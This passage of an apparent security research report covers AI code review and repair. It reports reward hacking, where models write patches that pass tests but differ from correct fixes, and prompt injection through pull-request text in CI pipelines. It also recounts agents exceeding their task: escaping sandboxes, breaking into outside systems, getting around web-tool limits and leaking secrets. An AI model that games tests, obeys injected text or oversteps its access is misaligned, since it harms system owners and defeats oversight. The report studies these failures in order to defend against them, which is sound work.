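A model that reviews pull requests is harder to reward because many flaws don't cause a crash. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) reports that running the code often provides a weak signal or none for vulnerability detection, so training relies on labels instead. *VULPO* (2025) describes a label-based reward that penalizes wrong verdicts. If the verdict is right, the reward depends on whether the model found the relevant lines and gave reasons that match the flaw's description or the fix's commit message.

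Rewards based on labels can make models miss more vulnerabilities. Nie and colleagues gave the most reward for naming the exact type of weakness and less for only recognizing that the code was vulnerable. Missed flaws rose sharply, probably because calling code safe was easier than naming the right type.

Tests are an imperfect reward for repairs as well. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports an experiment on 49 ordinary bug-fixing tasks in which a model tried to write patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. A stronger model finds more gaps in the same tests, and training would reward it for using them. The shop's test with two customers could serve as a reward for finding or repairing the invoice flaw, but someone would have to write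 such a test for every application in the training set.

### Giving the model past cases to read

PRGuard, the reviewer that separates identifying a flaw from proving it, consults a small library of lessons. Chen and colleagues wrote the lessons by hand from 14 incomplete fixes in five repositories. In each case, the project had repaired a vulnerability but left a related attack route open until a later patch.

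Chen and colleagues first ran PRGuard on these cases without the library. When it failed, they decided whether it had lacked evidence or had reasoned badly. If it lacked evidence, they added either a general rule for collecting code or a library entry, which describes a mechanism and specifies what related code to fetch. That code might be the definition of a security check or another page that does the same job. If it reasoned badly, they added extra guidance for the later stages. They kept a change only if it fixed the original failure without breaking a case that already worked. The finished library has 25 entries covering 21 mechanisms.

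The library's measured effect is tiny. On 19 vulnerable pull requests from other repositories, GPT-5.5 identified the flaw in 13 without the library and 14 with it, and DeepSeek went from 11 to 12. A difference of one case is within the normal variation between runs. This comparison may understate the value of the 14 past fixes, because some of their lessons became general rules that stayed on when the library was off.

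VIC-RAgent builds its library of past cases automatically by storing a report on each commit it flags as vulnerable. When it reviews a new commit, it retrieves the most similar case, if any is similar enough. When Chen, Sun and colleagues removed the stage that uses these cases, the system caught 46 of the 106 harmful commits instead of 51, but false alarms also fell, from 22 to 18. The stage also rechecks each suspected flaw by type, so the past cases may account for only part of the difference. To keep false alarms out of the library, the researchers used the benchmark's correct answers, which a team reviewing new code wouldn't have.

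Refute-or-Promote, the review process in which agents try to disprove each other's findings, uses two kinds of written material. The first is a brief on earlier flaws in the project, sibling libraries and similar code, which three agents write before a search. The hunting agents read this brief, and after each round they also learn which candidates survived and why others failed. The second is a set of 56 rules from the work on OpenSSL. Agarwal derived each rule from a specific failure or near miss, such as a false consensus or an overlooked precondition, and recorded the incident as the reason for the rule.

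About 30 of the rules carried over directly to wolfSSL. Both projects are cryptographic libraries written in C with similar internals, and Agarwal leaves open whether the rules would transfer to dissimilar software. These rules are mostly about mistakes reviewers make, so some might apply more widely than lessons about particular bugs. But Agarwal didn't run the process without them, so their contribution is unknown.

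### Turning an old fix into a search

A model can also read an old fix once and write a program that looks for the same mistake everywhere else. *KNighter* (Yang, Zhao et al., 2025) did this for the Linux kernel. One of the fixes involved devm_kzalloc, a function that reserves memory for a device driver and returns a null pointer on failure. A driver that uses the pointer without checking it may crash. Programmers had been fixing this mistake one driver at a time since at least 2017, but no tool searched for it systematically.

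KNighter's model describes the mistake behind a fix, plans how to detect it, and writes a checker for an existing static analysis tool. The checker must flag the code from before the fix but not the code from after it. KNighter then runs the checker on the whole kernel, has an agent look for false alarms among the reports, and refines the checker if there are too many. The checker for devm_kzalloc found three new vulnerabilities.

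KNighter produced 37 usable checkers from 61 past fixes, with a false-positive rate of about 35%. The checkers found 92 new bugs, which had been in the Linux kernel for 4.3 years on average. Developers confirmed 77 of these and fixed 57, and 16 received CVE numbers. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because the flaws were previously unknown and the kernel's own developers judged most of them. Repeating the search also takes little compute. devm_kzalloc appears more than 7,000 times in the kernel's code, and a checker can examine every use without calling a language model.

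KNighter's checkers are deliberately narrow because a broad rule is much harder to get right. For example, its model writes a rule about devm_kzalloc rather than about every function that might return a null pointer.

Variant search means looking for relatives of a known flaw, and it doesn't always need an exact rule. SecPRBench (Yang et al.) mentions that Google's Big Sleep started from a recent change to SQLite and found a loosely related vulnerability before release. Variants can also occur close to code that is already protected. For example, PRGuard found a flaw in a program that relays requests to language models. The program guarded against malicious web addresses in only two of the eight methods that needed protection.

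*TitanCA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for code resembling known vulnerabilities. It converts each new function into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar code, and compares it with the embeddings of known vulnerable functions. The main source of these has about 40,000 samples. A language model then checks whether each match reflects a real flaw. This check is essential because a repaired function closely resembles its vulnerable version. Functions without a match go to other models for further checks. By March 2026 the system had covered more than 127,000 repositories and found 203 vulnerabilities that developers confirmed and fixed. That total is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how many were found by matching.

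TitanCA can also learn from an organization's own experience. Zhang and colleagues developed it with GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, where the early version kept raising false alarms specific to the agency's code. They labeled a sample by hand, used a language model to label more, and fine-tuned their detection models on the labeled data.

Models could learn the opposite lesson from incident reports, which record flaws that the checks missed. The 40 vulnerable pull requests in Airbnb's test came from such reports, but the researchers used them only to test models. The online shop could write a short case that shows the lookup without an ownership check beside a page that includes the check. It should keep its most recent incidents out of this material and use them for testing. Otherwise, it will be measuring recall on flaws the model has just read about.

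### Bad labels and leaked answers

A model that reviews pull requests would ideally train on the changes that introduced past flaws. But advisories usually list only the fix, and the change that introduced the flaw is hard to trace, so most training sets take the functions that a fix modified and label the old versions vulnerable.

Such labels are often wrong, and some functions may have no right label. Yang and colleagues cite other researchers who argue that labeling single functions is ill-posed, because whether a function is vulnerable usually depends on the code that calls it. The function in SonicWall's example wrote to a block of memory without checking its size, and was safe only because every caller reserved enough space. Nie and colleagues trained a model on the original version of PrimeVul, a popular dataset, and it performed poorly. They blamed missing context and wrong labels,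 and excluded types of weakness for which most samples were mislabeled. They also found fixes that didn't make the code safe, so the "repaired" label can be wrong too.

The other problem is leakage, where test cases or their answers appear in the training data. Nie and colleagues removed any sample that shared a run of 20 tokens (short pieces of text) across their training and test sets. This filter can't remove what a model learned in its original training. In their test on the web server Nginx, the output of o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet seemed to reflect how the program processes request headers, although the harness hadn't shown them that code. Such knowledge is useful to somebody reviewing Nginx, but if it raises a model's test score, the score will overstate how well the model would do on the shop's private code.

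SecPRBench partially checks for leakage by comparing flaws fixed before and after each model's training cutoff (the date its training data ends). Yang and colleagues adjusted this comparison for differences in projects and types of flaw.

| Model | Change in recall after the cutoff | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −9.6 points | −22.0 to +2.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | −9.7 points | −22.4 to +2.9 |
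| GPT-5.6 sol | −7.3 points | −17.6 to +3.1 |
| GPT-6 luna | −6.5 points | −26.5 to +13.9 |
| GPT-6 sol | +2.6 points | −5.7 to +11.1 |

Four of the five models did worse on the newer flaws, as expected if there were leakage, but every interval includes zero. The data are consistent with no leakage and, for some models, with an effect of 20 points. The other three models can't be tested this way because the training data for Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 run through June 2026, when the benchmark ends, and GLM 5.3 has no documented cutoff. The date of a fix is also only a rough guide to whether a model was trained on it, because a fix from before the cutoff may be missing from the training data.

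### Do old cases help with new kinds of flaw?

Nie and colleagues left six types of weakness in Python and 14 in C and C++ out of fine-tuning. Their model did better on these than a version trained to answer without reasoning. It also beat larger models on Java, which wasn't in its fine-tuning data. But the Java test came from Juliet, a collection of test programs that also supplied some of the C and C++ training data, so the flaws may have followed familiar templates. The weaknesses left out of the 13,000 fine-tuning samples also weren't new to the model, because it had already been trained on much of the public internet.

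Zhang and colleagues report a less encouraging result from their own datasets, where good scores on code like the training data were a poor predictor of performance on other code. KNighter's checkers also can't find a kind of mistake that nobody has fixed before. This limit matters less if CSET is right that most newly discovered vulnerabilities are variants of known patterns. A model can learn from old cases to look for an ownership check on the invoice page, but it has to learn from the shop's own code or documents that accountants are allowed to read every invoice.

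None of these studies meets all the conditions for a convincing test, which would hold out whole projects and whole types of flaw, use only flaws disclosed after the model's training cutoff, and compare the same model with and without the past cases.

### The same training helps attackers

Rewarding a model for proving vulnerabilities also teaches it a skill that attackers want. The environments in *Feyospace-v1* can check both exploitation and repair, so they can train a model to do either, depending on which one is rewarded.

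Controlling a strong model's weights may not prevent this. Du and colleagues trained their planner only on runs with GPT-5.4 mini, and it then improved the performance of GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.1 without changing either model. Someone could pair a small trained planner with a rented model in the same way, and the model's developer could intervene only by noticing how the customer was using it.

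## What can go wrong when an AI agent runs inside the pipeline?

Text written by a stranger can steer the agent, or the agent can go beyond its task on its own. Either way, the damage depends mostly on what the agent can access, which can be a lot in a pipeline. The online shop's pipeline must hold a password for the shop's servers so that it can release software. Other pipelines hold access tokens that let a program change code, or the signing keys that prove an update comes from its real developer. Anyone who gained control of such a pipeline could send their own code to every user of the software.

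Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* that an agent working in a pipeline may inherit the pipeline's files, permissions and credentials. Pipelines had this access long before AI, but they used it to run fixed commands that maintainers had written. An agent chooses its actions after reading the code and the discussion around it, and on a public project almost anyone can add to that discussion.

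### Text that steers the agent

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it can't reliably tell the two apart. It can therefore follow a passage in a pull request as if it were an instruction, a problem known as prompt injection.

Wang and colleagues wrote a program that traces outsiders' text through workflows, the files that define automated jobs on GitHub. They ran it on 13,392 workflows that use AI-related add-ons. It flagged 519, and the researchers confirmed that an outsider could exploit 496 of them, or 3.7% of the total. The share is probably higher among workflows that run an agent, because 29% of the add-ons didn't use a language model. The researchers reported 187 cases to maintainers and received 26 responses. Maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases when the study came out, so most of the 496 rest on the researchers' judgment.

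Text can also do harm without giving the agent any instructions. A persuasive description can bias a review, so that the model accepts a change as safe when the code doesn't support that conclusion. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that a pull request's author controls its title and description and every comment, document and test it changes. They don't think ordinary contributors are malicious, but the assumption also covers stolen accounts and code written by other agents. GitHub's AI Scan avoids much of this text by skipping pull requests from forks, but this means it doesn't check strangers' code.

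Chen and colleagues trust the code that was in the repository before the pull request. In *Demystifying AI Exploits*, guidance published that July by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, Czarniak (2026) advises treating the whole codebase, including outside libraries, as untrusted input. The stricter rule seems right for a shop whose software depends on libraries that nobody there has read. But a reviewer can't find a missing ownership check without using the existing pages as evidence of what the shop normally does. A workable compromise is to use old code as evidence about the software but never as instructions.

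### Agents that exceed their task

Nobody had tricked Cloudflare's agents into editing source code to make their attacks work. Agents in security tests have gone much further.

In July 2026, AI agents running with reduced safeguards attacked outside systems during an OpenAI test of their hacking ability. According to a statement by OpenAI (2026), the agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. They escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they took solutions to the test from a production database. They also used four accounts on other services. OpenAI attributes the agents' actions to an extreme focus on solving the test.

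In October, Anthropic disclosed some milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes Claude running commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on its web tool. US government agencies ran some of the websites involved. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It then cut off live web access in all its internal tests, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*.

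Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers 43 runs in which the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model went beyond the intended scope in nine runs (21%), and its actions affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, which is no longer its standard practice.

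An agent that reviews invoice pages should misbehave far less often than this, because hacking tests ask for aggressive behavior and the testers had removed or reduced the usual safeguards. But a pipeline runs its agent far more often. If an agent overstepped in one of every 10,000 runs (a hypothetical rate), a team that makes 1,000 changes a month would have an incident about every ten months.

Agents have also leaked data during ordinary coding work. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, describes agents that published screenshots, some showing billing records, from more than 300 organizations.

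### What each defense prevents

Most of the usual defenses limit what an agent can do, regardless of why it misbehaves. Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 defenses against AI-driven vulnerability research. They found no measured outcome for least privilege, which means giving each program only the permissions it needs. They rated the evidence moderate for dividing a system into compartments and for having people review patches written by models. These grades concern software in general rather than pipelines, and none of the sources tested a defense against an AI attacker.

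The lack of measurements is less worrying for permissions than for a filter. If GitHub rejects every change made with a certain token, no text can cause an agent to make changes with it. Mandiant also suggests guard models that screen out malicious instructions before the agent reads them, but these can make mistakes like any other model. The main uncertainty about permissions is how often teams set them correctly.

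**Read-only access** stops the agent from changing the code, whether an outsider has manipulated it or it has exceeded its task on its own. The agent can still write a biased review or leak what it reads. Levi reports in *GitLost* that an outsider's text could make a GitHub agent reveal data from an organization's private repositories. A review agent should therefore be able to read only the repository it is reviewing.

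**Keeping secrets out of jobs that handle outside contributions** prevents either failure from exposing them. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, read all the settings stored on the computer instead, and leaked live passwords. The account seems to rely partly on the agent's own admission, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence of how often this happens. Mandiant extends the rule to personal data and recommends testing with synthetic records. A review job does need one secret, the API key for the model, but the harness can keep it outside the machine where the agent runs commands.

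**An isolated machine without open internet** mainly limits the damage from an agent that oversteps, but it also makes it harder for an agent steered by an attacker to send data out. Mandiant recommends containers with few privileges, so that a destructive command damages only the container. The best measured result for this kind of separation comes from Chrome, which began keeping websites in separate processes. Reports of flaws that let one site bypass the barrier to another fell from nine to two in six months. This is encouraging, though a browser is very different from a pipeline.

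Isolation often fails through bad configuration. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet, but someone had connected the test environment to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports a later check of evaluations that ran inside the company's own sandbox. Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through to outside resources it wasn't supposed to reach, but did find several misconfigurations that models had used. OpenAI's environment had no direct internet access. Its one permitted connection was to a service for installing software packages, which had an unknown flaw. Many pipelines need a similar service, so a team should treat that service as part of the isolation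 barrier and keep it patched.

**Separate jobs for reading and writing** mainly protect against steering. In the first job, an agent without write permission reads the stranger's code and lists its findings. A second job, with no model in it, posts the list as comments. This works only if the second job treats the agent's output as untrusted too, since a steered agent may produce whatever the stranger wants. For instance, if an agent suggests labels for bug reports, the job that applies them should accept only labels from a fixed list. Wang and colleagues found that 36% of the add-ons pass on output that later steps can use.

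A team should also restrict who can start an agent that has any power. Only 21 of the 1,033 add-ons had an explicit control for this, so most teams would have to add their own.

**Human approval of merges** keeps bad code out of the main branch, whatever caused it, provided the reviewer notices the problem. Mandiant advises limiting agents to opening pull requests, then running the usual tests and the original proof of vulnerability on the patched code before a person reviews it. According to Lbath and colleagues, maintainers merged every Linux kernel backport (a fix adapted for an older version) that one agent submitted, and 69% of the patches from another program. These results measure acceptance, so they show that people find many of the patches useful, but not whether they would catch a harmful one. Approval also comes too late to stop a leak while the agent is working, and a persuasive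 description that misleads the model may also mislead the reviewer.

**Logs** let a team find out what happened, though they prevent neither failure. Mandiant recommends recording which model version proposed a fix, which tests it passed and who approved the merge, in logs that nobody can alter. The team still has to search them. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for incidents and found three, but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, which dated from January 2026 and came to light only in August. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found no further cases of similar severity.

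Monitoring can prevent harm if it works fast enough. Anthropic now runs a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. Evidence on similar tools is mixed. Lbath and colleagues cite one vendor's AI intrusion detection system that reached 80% precision over 120 days, but also a test in which an AI system missed at least 40% of attack alerts. In another case, text planted in a log misled the model reading it, so an AI monitor can have the same weakness as the agent it watches.

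### A commenter and a fixer

Suppose the online shop publishes its code and accepts changes from strangers. It wants one agent to comment on pull requests and another to write fixes. A cautious setup would look like this:

| Permission | Agent that comments | Agent that writes fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Starts when | Anyone opens a pull request | An employee confirms a finding |
| Reads | This repository | This repository |
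| Changes code | No | Only on one new branch, with a token that soon expires |
| Posts or proposes | Findings, which a separate job posts | A pull request |
| Runs code | No | Yes, in an isolated container |
| Internet access | None | Only a package service that the shop controls |
| Passwords and signing keys | None | None |
| Merges or releases | No | No |

If a stranger manipulates the commenting agent, the worst likely result is a misleading comment or no warning about the missing ownership check. That could let a vulnerability through, particularly if the programmers rely on the agent or if changes need its approval to merge. But the agent can't alter the shop's code or access its customers' bills.

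The fixer can do more damage because it produces code that the shop may run. It might add an ownership check that lets everyone through, either by mistake or because something it read steered it. The test with two customers would catch that error, and a person reviews the change afterward. Giving the fixer the employee's description of the flaw without the stranger's pull request would remove one way to steer it, though the repository may still contain misleading text.

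The fixer's pull request also creates a less obvious risk, because opening it starts the pipeline, which builds and runs the new code. If that run has access to the release password, the code could use it even though the agent never had it. The shop should run the fixer's branch with no more access than it would give a stranger's branch, and should require separate approval for any change to the files that define the pipeline. For a fix as short as adding a missing ownership check, it may be simpler to have a programmer write it and give no agent permission to change code.

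## Do the vulnerabilities that models find get fixed?

Most of the vulnerabilities that models have found in other people's open-source software still have no fix. Companies that scan their own code seem to do much better, though they usually publish how many flaws they fixed but not how many remain. A finding protects users only after someone has confirmed it, reported it to the code's owner, and written, released and installed a patch. Models have made flaws easy to find, but the later steps still depend heavily on people.

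### Where findings pile up

The most detailed public record comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 it began Project Glasswing, in which it and about 50 partners use Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that the partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their software within a month, but gives no overall fix rate. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself, and its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) counts those findings by their status as of November 2.

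| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that a maintainer answered | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

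The largest backlog is at the first stage, where about 28,000 candidates, three-quarters of the total, have gone to neither an outside firm nor a maintainer. The second is between confirmation and reporting, where the firms have confirmed about 4,100 more findings than Anthropic has passed on from them to maintainers. Others had already reported some of these bugs, but Anthropic attributes many of the delays to limited capacity. The third backlog is with the maintainers, who have patched 12% of the findings they received.

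Part of the queue is deliberate, because Anthropic promises in its policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, not to send one project a large batch without first trying to agree on a pace. It also says that a human researcher generally confirms the reports. That is hard to reconcile with the dashboard, which shows that 63% of reports did not go through the outside firms, although some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

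### What "valid" includes

The 94.2% is the share of reviewed findings that the firms judged to be real. It includes bugs that had already been reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because ordinary use never reaches the faulty code. The program sends findings that look severe for review first, so the rate may not hold for those not yet reviewed.

Real findings can also be less serious than the model's rating suggests. Mythos Preview's 90.6% confirmation rate in May was for findings it had rated high or critical, but reviewers agreed with that rating for only 62.4% of those findings.

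The maintainers of curl, a file-transfer program built into billions of devices, apply a much stricter test. In late October they signed up for OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service for open-source projects, and on November 5 it sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the verdicts of the project he leads:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
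| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, which is close to the rate on Anthropic's dashboard, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. This is a harsh test, because the model had rated 44 of the reports low severity and curl had recently tightened its criteria for what counts as a vulnerability. Still, a firm judging whether bugs are real and a maintainer judging whether they endanger users can reach very different conclusions about the same list.

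### Why most reports have no patch

A patch count can be low for reasons other than poor findings. In May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity bugs reported to them, and Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Many reports were still within the 90 days maintainers normally get before details become public. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for those patches and may miss some. Maintainers were also so overloaded that several asked Anthropic to slow down.

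The first reason has weakened since then, at least for the unreviewed reports. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of these by May 22, so by November they were more than five months old. Lbath and colleagues count 165 patches for all the unreviewed reports sent by November. Even if every one of those patches fixed one of the oldest reports, about 85% of the oldest reports had no known fix. (The true share may be somewhat lower, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company has since stopped counting many reports that duplicated its own earlier ones.)

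Low severity probably explains more. Mythos Preview rated only 175 of those 1,129 bugs high or critical, and a volunteer with a few free hours a week has good reason to leave the rest unfixed. The patch count therefore depends on maintainers' time and priorities as well as the quality of the findings. It also can't show that the unreviewed findings are valid, because nobody has checked how many are false.

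Maintainers can be quick when they act. Anthropic's May update puts the average time to patch a severe Mythos finding at two weeks, but that average covers only findings already patched, so it leaves out slower fixes that are still unreleased. The Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes researchers' reports to software vendors and gives them 120 days to respond, provides a longer record. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to released fix stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the most recent quarter was 148 days, but it is based on only 28 fixed cases. None of these advisories credits an AI system, so they show how fast vendors work in general, not how they treat AI findings.

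These times make Anthropic's next deadline look tight. For flaws it reports from January 2027, the company aims to publish details once a patch is out, or after 30 days for high or critical severity flaws and 45 days for others, whichever comes first. It may grant 14 more days to a maintainer who is making progress. A shorter deadline may speed up vendors with paid staff, but overloaded volunteers could still be working on a fix when the details are published.

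### The load on maintainers

The security reports curl received went from mostly worthless to mostly correct in about a year. In May 2025 Stenberg announced that the project would immediately ban anyone who submitted AI "slop", and said it had not yet seen one valid security report made with AI help (Willison, 2025). The project confirmed only about 5% of that year's reports. In January 2026 it ended its bug bounty, which had paid for valid reports.

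By April the confirmed share had recovered to 15% or 16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of a post by Stenberg. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that reports were also arriving at twice the 2025 rate, more than one a day. These figures imply about six times as many confirmed vulnerabilities per month as in 2025. This made the workload worse in one respect, because work on a correct report continues after the point where a bogus one would be rejected. Someone has to write the fix, work out which versions have the flaw, prepare an advisory and get everything ready for a release.

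The curl maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* and earlier posts, Stenberg (2026) describes relief within days and time to work on features again. He saw almost no downside for the project, but admits nobody yet knows whether the break helped attackers. The pressure returned in the fall. The October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, one of them serious enough that the maintainers moved the release forward by a few weeks.

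Since October 26, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time with each flaw before users can install a fix. The change covers most of the workload, since over 90% of recent reports fall below high severity. It is a reasonable trade for minor flaws, but it also shows how little capacity the project had left.

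Other projects have had very different results. Lbath and colleagues cite a confirmed share of 97% at wolfSSL, the cryptography library.

Programs that pay for reports have struggled as well. The Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund that had rewarded people for finding flaws in open-source software since 2013, paused in March 2026. Agarwal attributes the pause to more AI-assisted submissions than the program could assess. HackerOne (2026), which runs the fund, wrote in its notice that it was looking for ways to ensure that discoveries lead to lasting repairs. The pause also affected projects that had no say in it, such as the JavaScript platform Node.js, which had relied on this money since 2016 (Node.js, *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*). Bounties make sense when the skill of finding flaws is scarce, but once repair is scarcer, paying for more reports mainly lengthens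 the queue. Lbath and colleagues recommend that funders put more money into review and patches instead.

### Does the route to the owner matter?

A check in the shop's own pipeline avoids much of this. The programmer who wrote the invoice page is still working on it, has permission to change it and doesn't need to coordinate a disclosure with anyone. It seems natural to expect that more of the flaws found this way get fixed. Lbath and colleagues collected evidence that appears to support this:

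| Route | Program | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the owner's workflow | OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 71% |
| Selected reports to outside maintainers | Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 93% |
| | Big Sleep | 87 | 94% |
| | FuzzingBrain | 62 | 58% |
| Bulk reports to outside maintainers | syzbot, within 90 days | 8,387 | 26% |
| | Anthropic, after review by a firm | 1,871 | 25% |
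| | Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 24% |
| | XBOW on HackerOne | 1,060 | 12% |
| | Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |

(The split of Anthropic's reports differs from the dashboard's by nine, but the total is the same.)

OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects that sign up for it. Its 71% fix rate is far above that of every bulk program, but Project Zero and Big Sleep did better without being part of the code owner's workflow. They sent few reports and prepared each one carefully. Project Zero, a team of human researchers at Google, also reported many of the flaws it found to large vendors with paid security staff. So flaws can get fixed without a pipeline, and at low volume a pipeline may not be the best way to do it.

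The closest thing to a fair comparison in the table is between OSS-Fuzz and syzbot. Both are automated fuzzing systems that predate language models, but 71% of OSS-Fuzz's reports were fixed within 90 days, compared with 26% of syzbot's. The remaining difference is that syzbot tests the Linux kernel, while OSS-Fuzz tests hundreds of projects that chose to join. The kernel may have more old code that nobody actively maintains.

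Fix rates are also hard to compare within one program. Maintainers fixed 25% of the Anthropic reports that firms had reviewed and 5% of those sent directly to maintainers, but the firms mostly received the more severe findings, so their review may not have caused the difference. Invalid reports alone don't explain the low rates, since companies had fixed only 12% of XBOW's reports even though they judged most of the closed ones genuine.

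OSS Scanner's first batch of findings for curl is a small test of a model whose reports go to projects that opt in. Within a few weeks, the maintainers had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems (73%), even though nearly all were minor. A high fix rate can therefore mean that maintainers spent their time on problems that hardly mattered. Curl is also an unusually diligent project, and Stenberg says it may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

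Companies that repair their own software report large numbers of fixes. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 that it found while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model. Customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, which Anthropic attributes largely to their fixing their own code. Neither figure comes with the number of flaws left unfixed. Chrome's record is more informative because it includes repair times. In 2026 its developers fixed outside reports in a median of 36 to 45 days, and those that credited an AI system in a median of 16 to 26 days. AI-found flaws evidently don't take longer to fix when paid staff own the code.

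Pipeline checks probably do get a larger share of flaws fixed, but nobody has measured how much larger. Even OSS-Fuzz tests code after it has been merged, and none of these programs counts how often programmers act on a model's comment on an open pull request. A company could measure the difference by showing a random half of such comments to the programmer immediately and filing the rest as ordinary bug reports a week after the merge, then comparing the share fixed after 90 days. It would have to leave out severe flaws, because it would knowingly release the flaws it held back.

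### Can models write the patches too?

If repair is the bottleneck, the obvious response is to have models make repairs too. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes such a system, the Defense Factory, which the company built during a security drive involving more than 250 people. Agents first merge duplicate findings, which made up 37% of the total, and try to reproduce the rest in an isolated copy of the affected service. They reproduced 19.5% of findings, and the false-positive rate after this step was 0.81%. Another agent finds the team responsible.

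An agent then reproduces the flaw again, writes a patch and runs the patched service to check that the attack no longer works and normal requests still do. A person reviews consequential changes before they go live. Agents wrote all the patches in this effort, and OpenAI later rolled back 0.53% of them.

Teams usually roll back a change because it broke something. A patch that leaves the vulnerability open breaks nothing, so it may stay in place for years. The 0.53% rollback rate is therefore good evidence that the patches rarely disrupted OpenAI's services, but much weaker evidence that they removed the flaws. Lbath and colleagues use this rate to place AI patching at expert level, which seems generous because OpenAI was reporting on its own system and didn't say how many fixes the rate covers.

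Merged patches are better evidence in one respect, because an outsider had to accept each one. Google's CodeMender checks that its patches fix the root cause and don't cause side effects before submitting them. Lbath and colleagues report that open-source projects accepted 72 of its fixes, but they don't report how many the projects rejected.

A good repair must pass the tests, but passing them doesn't prove that the repair is good. Suppose an agent fixes the shop's invoice page by adding an ownership check there. The test with two customers now passes. But if the shop also offers the invoice as a PDF through separate code, the second customer can still read it that way. In the Wasmtime case, a bounds check would fall short in the same way. Both patches block the attack in the test but leave its cause in place. The normal tests can't detect this, because they also passed before the patch.

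People also write incomplete fixes. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability completely. According to Stenberg, researchers now use their models to check each new set of curl fixes for omissions and similar flaws nearby.

A second model can review the patch before anyone merges it. On one benchmark of real vulnerabilities, current models repaired 80% to 84%. On another, a model acting as judge agreed with a careful human reading of the fix in 85% of cases. If the judge were 85% accurate on both good and bad patches, and its mistakes were independent of the patch writer's, then from 100 patches, 80 of them good, it would accept 71, of which 68 would be good. That raises the share of correct patches from 80% to 96%, but also rejects 12 good ones. The real improvement is probably smaller, because models miss some of the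 same problems when reviewing patches, as they do when searching for flaws.

Patches also vary widely in quality. Some of the patches that OSS Scanner sent to curl were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to study the long report and write the fix. One patch would have replaced correct code with the vulnerability that the report warned about.

Patch the Planet, which OpenAI founded with the security firm Trail of Bits, tries to spare maintainers this work. OpenAI lists more than 30 participating projects, including curl, Go and Python. According to HackerOne's *Patch the Planet*, outside researchers confirm each important flaw, develop or refine a fix and help test it, while maintainers keep control of their project. Maintainers have fixed 24% of the reported flaws, but Lbath and colleagues report that maintainers merged 69% of the patches from what appears to be the same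 program. Both figures could be right if most of the reports don't have a finished patch yet. In that case, the delay would come mainly from preparing good patches, and maintainers would be fairly willing to accept them.

### From a merged patch to a safe computer

"Patched" on Anthropic's dashboard means that the project has made a fix. Anthropic notes that this does not guarantee that many people have installed it. The project typically has to release the fix before users install it. Curl, for example, usually merges a fix as soon as it works, then publishes it with the next version, sometimes several weeks later.

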